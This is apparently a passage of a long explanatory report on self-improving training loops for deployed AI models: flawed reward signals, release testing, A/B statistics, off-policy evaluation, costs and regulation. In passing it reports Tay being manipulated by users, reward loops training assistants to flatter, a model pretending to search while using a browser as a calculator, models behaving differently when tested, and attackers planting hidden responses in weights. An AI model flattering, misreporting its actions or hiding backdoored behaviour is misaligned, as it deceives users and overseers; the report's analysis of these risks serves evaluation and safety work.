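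BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported that many of the worst messages came from a game in which a user told Tay to repeat something. Fortune (2016) also reported that Tay seemed designed to repeat users' statements to engage them. Repeating a sentence on request requires no learning. But repetition can't explain other messages, such as Tay's reply that the Holocaust was made up when someone asked whether it had happened.

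Before the launch, Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it. This suggests that it learned from what users wrote, but it's unclear how, or whether its weights changed during those 16 hours. Tay's attackers could supply the offensive words themselves. Users can't do this directly in a loop that trains only on ratings, but Hillel and colleagues' attacker got the model to write the words and then rated its responses.

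### Do long-term measures repair the signal?

If the problem is that people approve too soon, the operator could base the reward on later signals. It could reward the model when users come back (*retention*), or ask users weeks later whether they regret following its advice. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction, which is a version of this idea, but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

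Waiting does help with lies that users later discover, as when the traveller gets to the airport without a ticket or the customer sees that the $40 never arrived. Retention may also penalize some flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users who notice flattery stop conversing with the chatbot and use it only for practical tasks.

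But another user in that study wrote that lonely people begin to accept the flattery. Suppose an honest assistant keeps 600 of its 1,000 users for a year. A flattering one drives away 50 of those 600 but keeps 80 lonely users who would otherwise have left. Retention rises to 630, so a loop that rewards retention trains the assistant to flatter.

Regret is a better measure in principle, but people can regret only what they come to see as a mistake. Someone whose political views have hardened after months of the assistant agreeing with them may be delighted with it. A customer who wrongly received a cash refund for a gift-card purchase will not regret it, because the loss fell on the shop.

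Late scores also make the problems of stale data and credit assignment much worse. At Composer's fastest pace, a score that arrived after 90 days would apply to a model about 430 versions old, and the user might have had hundreds of conversations by then.

Rewarding long-term results could even make manipulation worse, because the model could earn more reward by influencing a person over many conversations. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work that predicts this. In their trials, training over as many as ten steps of a conversation did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two, but the training was too unstable to settle the question. None of the experiments described here used retention or regret as the reward, so the case that either would fix the problem is still mostly theoretical.

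Long-term measures are safer for checking the model than for rewarding it, especially when they concern facts instead of feelings. The refund shop could ask a random sample of customers after 30 days whether their money had arrived, and compare their answers with what the assistant promised. That would expose false promises, but the shop would still need a supervisor to find refunds it should not have paid.

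## How can a bad update be caught?

A loop's reward can keep rising while the model learns to cheat or flatter, so the operator needs other ways to judge an update. A careful release process puts each new checkpoint through several stages, starting with tests that no customer sees.

| Stage | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Large losses on familiar cases | Small losses and new kinds of request |
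| Tests outside the task | Forgotten skills, weaker refusals | Anything nobody thought to test |
| Copied traffic | New faults on current requests | Customers' reactions, very rare faults |
| Small live share | Broken tools, sudden changes in behaviour | Small losses, slow harm |
| A/B test | Differences in what customers do | Harm that customers can't see or don't mind |
| Rollback | Nothing by itself, but it ends the harm from a known fault | Harm already done |

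### Testing on old cases

The refund shop releases a new checkpoint if it does at least as well as the old one on 300 old requests. Small declines can easily pass this test. Suppose the two checkpoints get different results on 10% of requests, and the new one is one percentage point worse overall. By chance, it will still match or beat the old one on the 300 requests about a third of the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare models A and B:

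n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

δ is the difference to detect, and ω² measures how much the gap between the models' abilities varies from question to question. Each σ² measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary at random, and K is the number of answers that model gives to each question. The first factor is about 7.85 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

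With one set of Miller's example values (ω² = 1/9 and each σ² = 1/6), the smallest difference that 300 requests can reliably detect is about 11 points if each model answers once. Ten answers per request would lower this to 6 points. Successive checkpoints of one model usually resemble each other more than Miller's two models do, so the shop could probably detect somewhat smaller differences.

The formula assumes that both models answer the same questions, so neither gets an easier set. On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a difference between two models' overall scores had to reach 11 points to be statistically significant when each model answered each question once. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many answers to each question lowered that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

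The shop could also change what counts as passing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses *equivalence tests*, in which the operator decides beforehand how large a change it can tolerate, and a checkpoint passes only if the data rule out a larger one. If the shop can tolerate a two-point decline, a checkpoint with a measured decline of 0.5 points and a margin of error of 3 points fails, because the true decline could be 3.5 points. The paper also compares a model with itself to see how much "drift" the test reports when nothing has changed. This is a useful precaution because, according to a finding the paper cites, typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

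### Abilities and safety outside the task

The shop needs separate tests for the assistant's refusals, its sycophancy and its other skills. The tests OpenAI required before the GPT-4o release did not cover sycophancy.

A narrow set of tests can miss a fault that a broader set would catch. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. The company added it to its coding tool in April 2026, after it had passed several weeks of internal testing. When users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop. The company removed the instruction four days after releasing it. The instruction was a change to the prompt, but a bad change to the weights could pass narrow tests in the same way.

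More tests also bring more false alarms. If the shop runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of failing a harmless update, a harmless update will fail at least one 64% of the time. Repeating a failed test on new cases is safer than ignoring the failure.

### Running on copied traffic

The shop can also run the new checkpoint on a copy of the past week's requests without sending its replies. During this test, the payment tool has to return a simulated result so that the checkpoint doesn't pay the blender customer another $40.

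Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write another, and used a model judge to count instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After release, they compared the predicted rates with the real ones.

When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. But its predictions of GPT-5.4's exact rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was on how often a model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The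 researchers trace most of the largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one, which better engineering could reduce.

Copied traffic also makes it harder for a model to behave well only when it is being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the copied conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. With only 3,500 copied requests, the refund shop would almost certainly see a fault that affects one reply in 1,000, but would probably miss one that affects one in 10,000. The method also usually generates only one reply, so it can't show that customers give up when the assistant keeps asking for photos.

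### Starting with a few customers

Next, the shop could send 5% of its requests, or 25 a day, to the new checkpoint. If the checkpoint pays every refund twice, the mistake affects 25 customers a day instead of 500. In a week, the shop would have an 83% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of replies, but only a 16% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%.

Faults that affect few users can go unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that began sending 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025. The company's standard tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups failed to catch it. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests for that model. Two other bugs appeared in the meantime, which made users' reports seem contradictory.

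None of these bugs came from training, but they show why an operator should avoid changing several things at once. If the shop updates the model, the prompt and the payment software on the same day, it may not know which change to undo.

### How many cases does an A/B test need?

To find out whether the new checkpoint is better for customers, the shop can divide its requests equally between the two versions. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a common rule for the number of cases each version needs:

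n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, for the same 80% chance of detection and 5% false-alarm risk as before. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p).

Suppose 20% of customers confirm that the assistant solved their problem, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 20.5%. Each version then needs

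16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.005² = 102,400 cases

At 500 requests a day, the shop would take 410 days to collect enough for both versions. Larger differences need far fewer cases.

| Rise in success | Cases per version | Days for the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,024 | 4 |
| 2 points | 6,400 | 26 |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 102 |
| 0.5 points | 102,400 | 410 |

The 5% live share can't replace this test, because with such an unequal split the shop would need about five times as many requests in total.

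Cursor's Tab model gets 204,800 requests in about 45 seconds. But the formula assumes that cases are independent, and requests from the same programmer are not. Miller found that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error. Cursor would therefore need to count programmers as well as requests, and run the test long enough to include different times of day.

### How often can a small product update?

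The refund shop can't confirm a small improvement every week, because a week's A/B test gives it only 1,750 cases per version, enough to detect a change of about 3.8 points. If a new checkpoint were one point worse, the test would detect the decline only about 11% of the time. Ten such updates could add up to a ten-point decline without any single test detecting a drop.

The shop could confirm about 14 updates a year if each improved success by two points, but only three or four if each improved it by one. It would do better to combine several weeks of training into one larger update and test that properly. It could still release weekly, but it would have to rely on offline tests for small changes and use live results mainly to catch disasters. Keeping a small group of customers on an old checkpoint would help it measure the combined effect of the updates.

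### Rolling back

To undo an update, the shop needs the old checkpoint and the prompt and tool versions that went with it. It should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as a doubling in the share of drafts the clerk rejects. Otherwise, staff may spend days debating whether a bad week was just chance.

Restoring the old checkpoint doesn't recover money the assistant has wrongly paid. The faulty version's drafts also remain in the log, and training on them could give the next version the same fault. Because the log records which checkpoint wrote each draft, the shop can remove them or score them again before training. Gradual drift is harder to undo because last week's checkpoint probably has most of it too, so the shop should also keep some much older versions.

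A failure can also improve later tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

### Why does a test set wear out?

The refund shop's release gate rejects any checkpoint that scores lower than the current one on the same 300 requests. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same request, the released version's score can never fall, even if its real quality does. Some checkpoints will pass because they happen to suit those 300 requests, and the next checkpoint will start from them, so the test influences the model even though the test answers never enter the training data.

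Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to demonstrate the problem. Each example had 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no method could really predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They picked the numbers that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and a separate test set, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on that test set and about 50% on fresh data.

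The same thing happens when an operator picks the best of many versions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for better prompts for 11 open models. Reporting the winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it overstated performance by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. This approach was right about whether the new prompts beat the default in 109 of 176 comparisons. Their own method, which repeatedly chooses on one half of the questions and scores on the other, was right in 167. The comparison favours their method, because that method also supplied the rule for calculating the right answer.

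Fresh test cases are the simplest remedy, but they are expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number needed to test T successive models on fresh cases:

T · ln(2T/q) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error in any score and q is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For 52 weekly updates, an error of 5 points and a 5% chance, the shop would need about 1,530 new cases a week. A supervisor would have to decide nearly half of all its requests. The formula is cautious, so a smaller number might do, but the shop will probably have to reuse some cases.

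The shop can make its 300 test requests last longer by revealing less about the results. Dwork and colleagues' program reports only the training score when the training and test scores roughly agree, and otherwise reports the test score with random noise added. More simply, the shop could tell its engineers only whether a checkpoint passed. It could also replace some of the 300 requests every month and keep another set sealed for a quarterly check.

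A second remedy is to track a measure that is never used as the reward. If the shop trains on the clerk's approval, it can check whether customers received the promised money. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing on the acceptance rate of coding suggestions could favour lots of short, simple ones, so the company also began measuring how much accepted text stays in the code. But if an operator chooses every release by the same measure, that measure will slowly become less reliable too.

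The third remedy is for people to read randomly chosen outputs. A supervisor who reads 50 drafts a week has a 92% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of them, and a 39% chance of seeing one that affects 1%. Random selection matters because customers won't complain about mistakes that benefit them. The supervisor also shouldn't know which version wrote each draft.

### Can old logs replace a live test?

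The shop has thousands of scored drafts from the old checkpoint, but these show only what happened after the replies it chose. *Inverse propensity weighting* uses them to estimate how well a new checkpoint would have done. It applies the importance weights used in training to the average reward:

V(π_new) ≈ (1/n) · Σ r_i · π_new(y_i | x_i) / π_old(y_i | x_i)

Here r_i is the reward for the old reply y_i to request x_i. In the earlier example, the old assistant's immediate refunds had a weight of 2 and its photo requests had a weight of 0.75. If 20 of 100 old drafts were refunds with an average reward of 0.9, and the other 80 were photo requests with an average reward of 0.7, the estimate is

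(20 × 2 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.75 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.78

compared with 0.74 for the old assistant. The shop gets this estimate without sending a single new reply.

The method fails when the two versions differ a lot. If one kind of reply rises from 1% of the old version's drafts to half of the new one's, a few heavily weighted drafts dominate the estimate. A week's 3,500 drafts then provide only about as much information as 139 equally weighted ones. If the old version never gave that kind of reply, the logs contain no data on how well it would work.

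Long replies make this worse, because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the new version makes each token in a 300-token reply 2% more likely, the reply's weight is about 380.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) avoids much of this by weighting the assistant's choice of tool and style instead of its exact words. It also divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased. The refund shop could weight the decision to refund, refuse or ask for a photo, but it would have to assume that the new version words each kind of reply about as well as the old one did.

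For a language model, it is often easier to generate new replies and have a judge score them. Because reliable grading is expensive, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adjusts a cheap judge's scores using a smaller number of trusted labels, and checks the adjustment separately for each version of the model. If the judge overrates flattery and the new version flatters more, an adjustment based only on the old version could make the new one look better when it is worse.

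### What do companies do?

Cursor runs its test suites, including its own CursorBench, before each release of Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe these as a check for significant regressions, so Cursor doesn't have to show that a checkpoint is better before releasing it. This makes releases every five hours possible, but it lets small declines through. Composer's habit of asking too many questions evidently got past the tests.

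GitHub is stricter about updating the model behind Copilot's next-edit suggestions, which predict a programmer's next change. It trains dozens of candidate models a month, runs them on targeted test cases, and has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them. It then tries the most promising in A/B tests on a small share of live requests. Over one summer, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace the model it had released in May.

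A high bar is sensible with so many candidates. If a company A/B tested thirty models and none was better than the current one, there would still be about a 53% chance that at least one looked significantly better. The model that finally passed in November had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate and made 24.5% fewer suggestions. If the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept, the total number accepted fell by about 4%. Programmers had complained about too many suggestions, so they may have wanted this, but the acceptance rate alone would not show the drop.

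AI Engineer reports that Trajectory's customers run their own tests on each update before approving it. Baseten, which hosts Trajectory's models, first checks that each checkpoint still works after changes that make it run faster, such as storing some weights less precisely. Baseten says failures at this step happen hourly under continual learning, so the check has to be automatic. Checkpoints that pass can go into A/B tests.

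A customer needs good evidence to decide whether to approve an update. If the refund shop bought weekly updates and tested each on its 300 old requests, its manager could spot a serious failure but would otherwise approve or reject updates largely by chance.

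## Why are such loops still uncommon as products?

### How uncommon are they?

No published survey has counted self-improvement loops. Several have counted teams that train a model's weights at all, which gives an upper limit.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose AI agents served real users. Fourteen teams used models as the developer supplied them. Five fine-tuned on examples, three of them only for some large clients. One, which worked on scientific discovery, used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Even if the sample were random, one case in 20 would be consistent with a true share of teams using such models from under 1% to about 25%, and the researchers found some of these teams through their own contacts.

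Larger surveys give higher figures. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, with 1,340 responses from late 2025, reports that 57% of organizations don't fine-tune, so up to 43% do. In Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, from May and June 2026, 80% of respondents adapted models by prompting, 26% by fine-tuning and 22% by reinforcement learning. Most respondents to these surveys build AI products for a living, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are surely less common among ordinary businesses.

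Fine-tuning may also have become less common. A 2025 survey by Amplify Partners, an investment firm that also worked on the 2026 survey, put it at 41%. However, the two surveys had different respondents and perhaps different wording.

The 22% figure for reinforcement learning looks too high. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), which presents results from the same survey, reports that only 17% used open models their own team had fine-tuned, and 48% had no fine-tuning pipeline. Some respondents may have used a provider's training service, or counted any adjustment based on feedback as reinforcement learning.

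A loop also requires repeated training on the product's own outputs, which none of these questions covered. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI, thinks very few companies do this. In *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), Voss describes a split between a small elite that trains continuously, such as Cursor and Cognition, and everyone else, who improves the prompts, tools and tests around a fixed model.

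### Is there too little feedback?

Most teams already have the first parts of a loop. In LangChain's survey, 89% of organizations had some way to record what their agents did. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed systems relied on people to check outputs, which means many products already generate something like the refund clerk's verdicts.

Deployed systems often have low traffic, which makes it hard to confirm that an update helped, because that can take thousands of cases. In the same study, 43% of deployed systems served hundreds of users, while 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million a day. Low traffic is less of an obstacle to training, because a small product can often collect enough examples. Keeta's last update needed only 280 corrected failures.

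Feedback can also arrive too late. One team's insurance agent got feedback only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Coding tools avoid this wait by using automatic tests, which probably helps explain why the best-known loops are in coding.

Test cases are scarcer than feedback. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of cases with expected answers and relied instead on A/B tests, users' comments and monitoring. The share with such cases was higher among LangChain's respondents, but still only 52% tested their agents on them. A team without such cases could still compare two checkpoints on live users, but it would have no release gate to stop a bad one before customers saw it.

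Many teams avoid automatic changes even when no training is involved. Only 9% of the deployed systems Pan and colleagues surveyed used a program to optimize prompts, while in 79% people wrote the prompts, sometimes with a model's help. Prompt optimization works on closed models and can cost less than $100, so access and computing costs don't explain why it is rare. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed wanted methods they could control and understand, and cheaper training wouldn't change that.

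### Who looks after the training?

Goedecke doubts that a training run can be left unsupervised, and also cites the history of fine-tuning. In 2023, many people expected companies to fine-tune models on their own code. The idea was largely abandoned because the tuned models didn't learn how the code worked. Goedecke reasons that automatic fine-tuning is unlikely to succeed where deliberate attempts failed, and that if it did work, the big coding companies would already be selling models tuned to each customer's code.

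This is a better argument against teaching a model facts than against changing its habits. Composer's reward, for example, doesn't require it to memorize anyone's code. Retrieval also wasn't enough for at least one company. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, whose software uses a type system that doesn't appear in public training data. Giving a model the relevant documents produced an 11% pass rate on the company's coding tests. Agents and tools raised the rate to about 60% with leading models, but each response took about two minutes. C3 AI now uses a model it trained itself for this work.

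Training still takes skilled people, who usually cost more than the computing. Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information, spent less than $450,000 on computing for the final training run of its own model. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told Lorica that the whole two-year effort cost about $40 million, including people and infrastructure. The company had first tried simple LoRA fine-tuning, which improved the model on the target tasks but made it worse at others.

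Thomson Reuters trained a model in law on a mixture of 200 billion tokens. That is a far larger job than tuning a refund assistant, and the project wasn't a loop. C3 AI managed with a small data-science group. An operator doesn't need 30 scientists and engineers, but it needs at least one person who can tell a bad training run from a good one.

### What happens when a better model comes out?

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed complained that a new version of the underlying model forces them to repeat expensive training. Goedecke raises the case of a business that spends six months adapting a model to its work, after which the developer releases a better one. The adapter probably won't transfer to the new model, so the business has to choose between the adapted model and the more capable one.

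Suppose the refund shop's base model gets 80% of drafts right, and six months of training raise this to 86%. If a new base model gets 85% right without any of that training, the trained model's lead over the best untrained one shrinks from six points to one. The new model might reach 89% with training, but the shop would have to pay for that training too.

The customers' messages, the correct outcomes and the scoring rules are useful with any model. The scored drafts are less useful because the old model wrote them, but the shop could have the new model answer the same requests. C3 AI has repeated its training process across five generations as better open models have appeared, so the problem is manageable for a company that expects it.

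Businesses also change models more slowly than developers release them. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests it examined for March 2026, almost two years after its release. A tuned model could have earned back its cost in that time. Training makes it harder to switch to a newer model, but prompts don't always work after an upgrade either. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues kept older models running because newer ones broke its workflow.

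### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

An operator can train a model only if it has the weights or the model's owner sells training as a service. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models. If one of these teams loses access to a training service, its loop can end abruptly.

OpenAI ran one of the best-known services, and is closing it in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the dates.

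| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model there |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of o4-mini and suggested an untuned model as the substitute. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini was the only model customers could train by reinforcement learning, and asked whether money spent on tuning would be wasted once OpenAI retired the base model.

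OpenAI's reason, given in an email that Sawers quotes, was that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, prompting is now cheaper and faster, and the company is "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". A year earlier, it had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as the "tailored option".

The explanation is plausible for the jobs it mentions, since a business that once fine-tuned a model to produce a fixed format can now ask for that format in a prompt. It is less convincing for a loop that learns from outcomes, such as which refund decisions turn out well, because nobody can put that information in a prompt before learning it. OpenAI may also have had other reasons, and one developer in the thread suspected a shortage of processors. Still, OpenAI could see how many customers used the service, and it would have been unlikely to close a training business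 that was growing fast.

Closed weights can't fully explain why these loops are uncommon. In May 2026, according to Sawers, businesses could still pay to fine-tune Gemini models through Google and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon. Open models are also widely available. Yaron reports that 45% of respondents used one, but only 17% used one that their team had tuned. More than six in ten of the teams that had weights they could train didn't train them.

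### Whose data is it?

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. One team that handles medical records has a contract that bars its model provider from training on them. That contract would rule out a loop run by the provider, though the team might still be able to train its own model.

The problem is harder for a company that serves many businesses. Suppose a software firm sells refund assistants to 200 shops, which together produce 10,000 scored drafts a week. A single model could learn from all the drafts, but it might reveal one shop's fraud checks to another shop's customers, and each shop's corrections would improve its competitors' assistants. Separate models would avoid both problems, but each would have an average of only 50 drafts a week to learn from.

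Data is also harder to delete once a model has trained on it. If a customer asks the shop to erase a conversation, the shop can remove it from the log in seconds. To remove its influence from the weights with certainty, the shop would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on that conversation and train again without it.

Goedecke adds a security concern. A malicious message usually works only if the model already has the access the attacker wants, such as the ability to make payments, but an attacker who corrupts the weights can wait until the model gets that access. If the refund assistant learned a hidden response in March, the attacker could use it in June, after the shop had connected the assistant to its payment system.

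Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls weight updates "a trust problem" as well as a problem of tools because of these concerns. Privacy and ownership restrict what a provider can do with its customers' data. They are less of an obstacle for a shop that trains its own assistant on its own refunds, so something else is probably stopping most such shops.

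### Serving many versions

A provider that gives each customer a different version of a model has to store every version, send each request to the right one, and test and roll back each one separately. Goedecke argues that this would make it practically impossible for a large developer to ensure that every version is safe.

The computing cost depends on whether customers can share a graphics processor. Renting one at $3 an hour costs $26,280 a year if it runs all the time. The refund shop handles 182,500 requests a year, so having its own processor would add about 14 cents per request. If 100 similar shops kept separate LoRA adapters on one shared base model, each would pay about $263 a year. The processor would have to handle 50,000 requests a day, or one every 1.7 seconds on average, which is realistic for a small model that writes short replies.

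Sharing works only while the shops use the same base model. Each shop also still has to test its own adapter, because an adapter trained on one shop's refunds can fail in ways that other shops' adapters don't.

### What does the law require?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. For example, a hiring tool that learns from the performance of the people it recommended would have no data on how the rejected applicants would have done, so an early bias could reinforce itself.

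Article 43 of the Act also requires a new assessment when such a system changes substantially, unless the provider described the change at the first assessment. A provider that wanted to update a hiring tool every day would therefore have to set limits on the updates in advance.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund assistant falls into neither group, so Article 15 explains little about why such assistants don't learn today.

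The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already applies a similar idea to medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, manufacturers have been able to submit a *predetermined change control plan* instead, which describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

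Under such a plan, a manufacturer could retrain a scan-reading program on images from new machines, provided each version passed the agreed tests. The plan is in effect a release gate approved by a regulator. Approval would be much harder to get for a loop whose changes depended on what doctors rewarded, because the manufacturer couldn't describe those changes beforehand.

### The case that loops will spread

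Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) disagrees with the sceptics and calls continual learning for narrow tasks "essentially solved". Baseten, which sells infrastructure for running and training models, argues that companies already collect the data, can fine-tune on it repeatedly with existing tools, and can retrain if their requests change. A model that handles only insurance claims also has few other abilities for an update to damage. Baseten sees the hard problem as building a model that works like an employee, who does tasks nobody listed in advance and may hear an instruction only once.

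Keeta and Cursor have shown that a company can run a loop on a fairly narrow task. But Baseten, which would profit if loops were common, says that ten rounds of fine-tuning on 100,000 examples differ little from one round on a million, and that a single round at the start is often enough. If that is right, most businesses with a narrow task can train once and stop, which would help explain why loops are rare.

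Training a model on its own outputs for several rounds should work somewhat better than doing it once, since each round starts from a better model. The advantage can be small, as in the maths experiment by Singh and colleagues. A loop has a clearer advantage when the work keeps changing, such as when new kinds of false refund claim appear.

Better tools are also making training easier. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) argues that few companies customized models because no training platform was reliable, fast and cheap enough. Customers of its service, Tinker, supply the data and write the training program, and the company runs the processors. Tinker started with 14 open models and has added more than 20, the largest with a trillion weights. The company says it has cut prices and never trains on customers' content. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a rival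 service. Anthony's *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (2026) reports that a Google team has built OpenRL, software for running reinforcement learning on Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers.

Some large companies have begun to use such tools. Forrester's *the market is finally making fine tuned models happen* gives Thomson Reuters, Harvey and the insurer Travelers as examples, but calls the pace across most businesses "a relative trickle". It also notes that Databricks and ServiceNow have stopped developing their own general models. Most of its examples are models specialized with a company's data or expertise, which can be done without a loop.

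A specialized model can be worthwhile even if it handles only some of the work. Thomson Reuters uses its own for 5% to 10% of the work in its legal assistant, mainly to review large collections of documents. The refund shop could likewise train a model for its most common requests and leave the rest to a commercial one.

Investors expect the market for loops to grow. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups built around some form of learning after release, though some update memories or instructions instead of weights. Trajectory raised $15 million at its launch, according to MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop*. TrustList's *Trajectory raises $45M Series A for a self-serve post-training platform* reports a later round that valued the company at $300 million. *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley,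 November 2026) reports an even larger round for a company with similar ambitions.

This money is evidence of investors' hopes, and it would be more persuasive if the startups' customers had published gains from live use. Gradient Flow expects weight updates to be adopted first where work is valuable, plentiful and easy to judge, which is much truer of Cursor than of a typical business.

### Would a loop pay for the refund shop?

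The shop can estimate this by comparing the cost of training with the value of the extra good drafts. If a good draft saves the clerk one minute and a bad one wastes three, turning a bad draft into a good one saves four minutes, worth $2 at $30 an hour. That estimate is generous, since Intercom charges $0.99 for a whole resolution.

At 182,500 requests a year, each percentage point of improvement produces 1,825 more good drafts, worth $3,650. The shop has to measure the improvement against the best it could do with prompts and memory, which cost much less.

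Suppose that setting up the training takes an engineer 80 hours at $100 an hour. Each update then needs:

- 20 hours on a graphics processor at $3 an hour, or $60
- 16 hours of an engineer's time, or $1,600
- 10 hours of a supervisor's time at $40 an hour to prepare and judge test cases, or $400

The $3 is the price Tan and colleagues assumed in 2026, and 20 hours is near the top of the range for a night of sleep-time training. The wages and working hours are guesses. The table compares one update with monthly updates, on the assumption that a shared server costs no more per request than the shop's current model.

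| Arrangement | First-year cost | Improvement needed at 500 requests a day | Requests a day needed if the improvement is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update, shared server | $10,060 | 2.8 points | 690 |
| Monthly updates, shared server | $32,720 | 9.0 points | 2,240 |
| One update, own processor | $36,340 | 10.0 points | 2,490 |
| Monthly updates, own processor | $59,000 | 16.2 points | 4,040 |

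The shop might reasonably train once. A monthly loop would have to improve the shop's drafts by an average of nine points more over the year than a good prompt could. Most of the live tests described earlier found much smaller gains, although Echo's acceptance rate rose by ten points or more.

Cheaper computing would hardly help, because processor time for training accounts for only $720 of the $32,720 first-year cost of monthly updates on a shared server. Even if it were free, the required improvement would fall only from 9.0 points to 8.8. Reducing the engineer's time would help far more. If a service like Trajectory's cut it to one hour per update, the first-year cost would fall to $14,720 and the required improvement to about four points, not counting the service's fee.

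A loop can also save money by making a cheaper model good enough to use. If the shop spends 5 cents per request on a commercial model and a trained one costs a fifth as much, the shop saves $7,300 a year. That is worth as much as two points of improvement but still covers less than a quarter of the cost of monthly updates. At 50,000 requests a day, the same saving would be $730,000 a year, enough to pay for several engineers.
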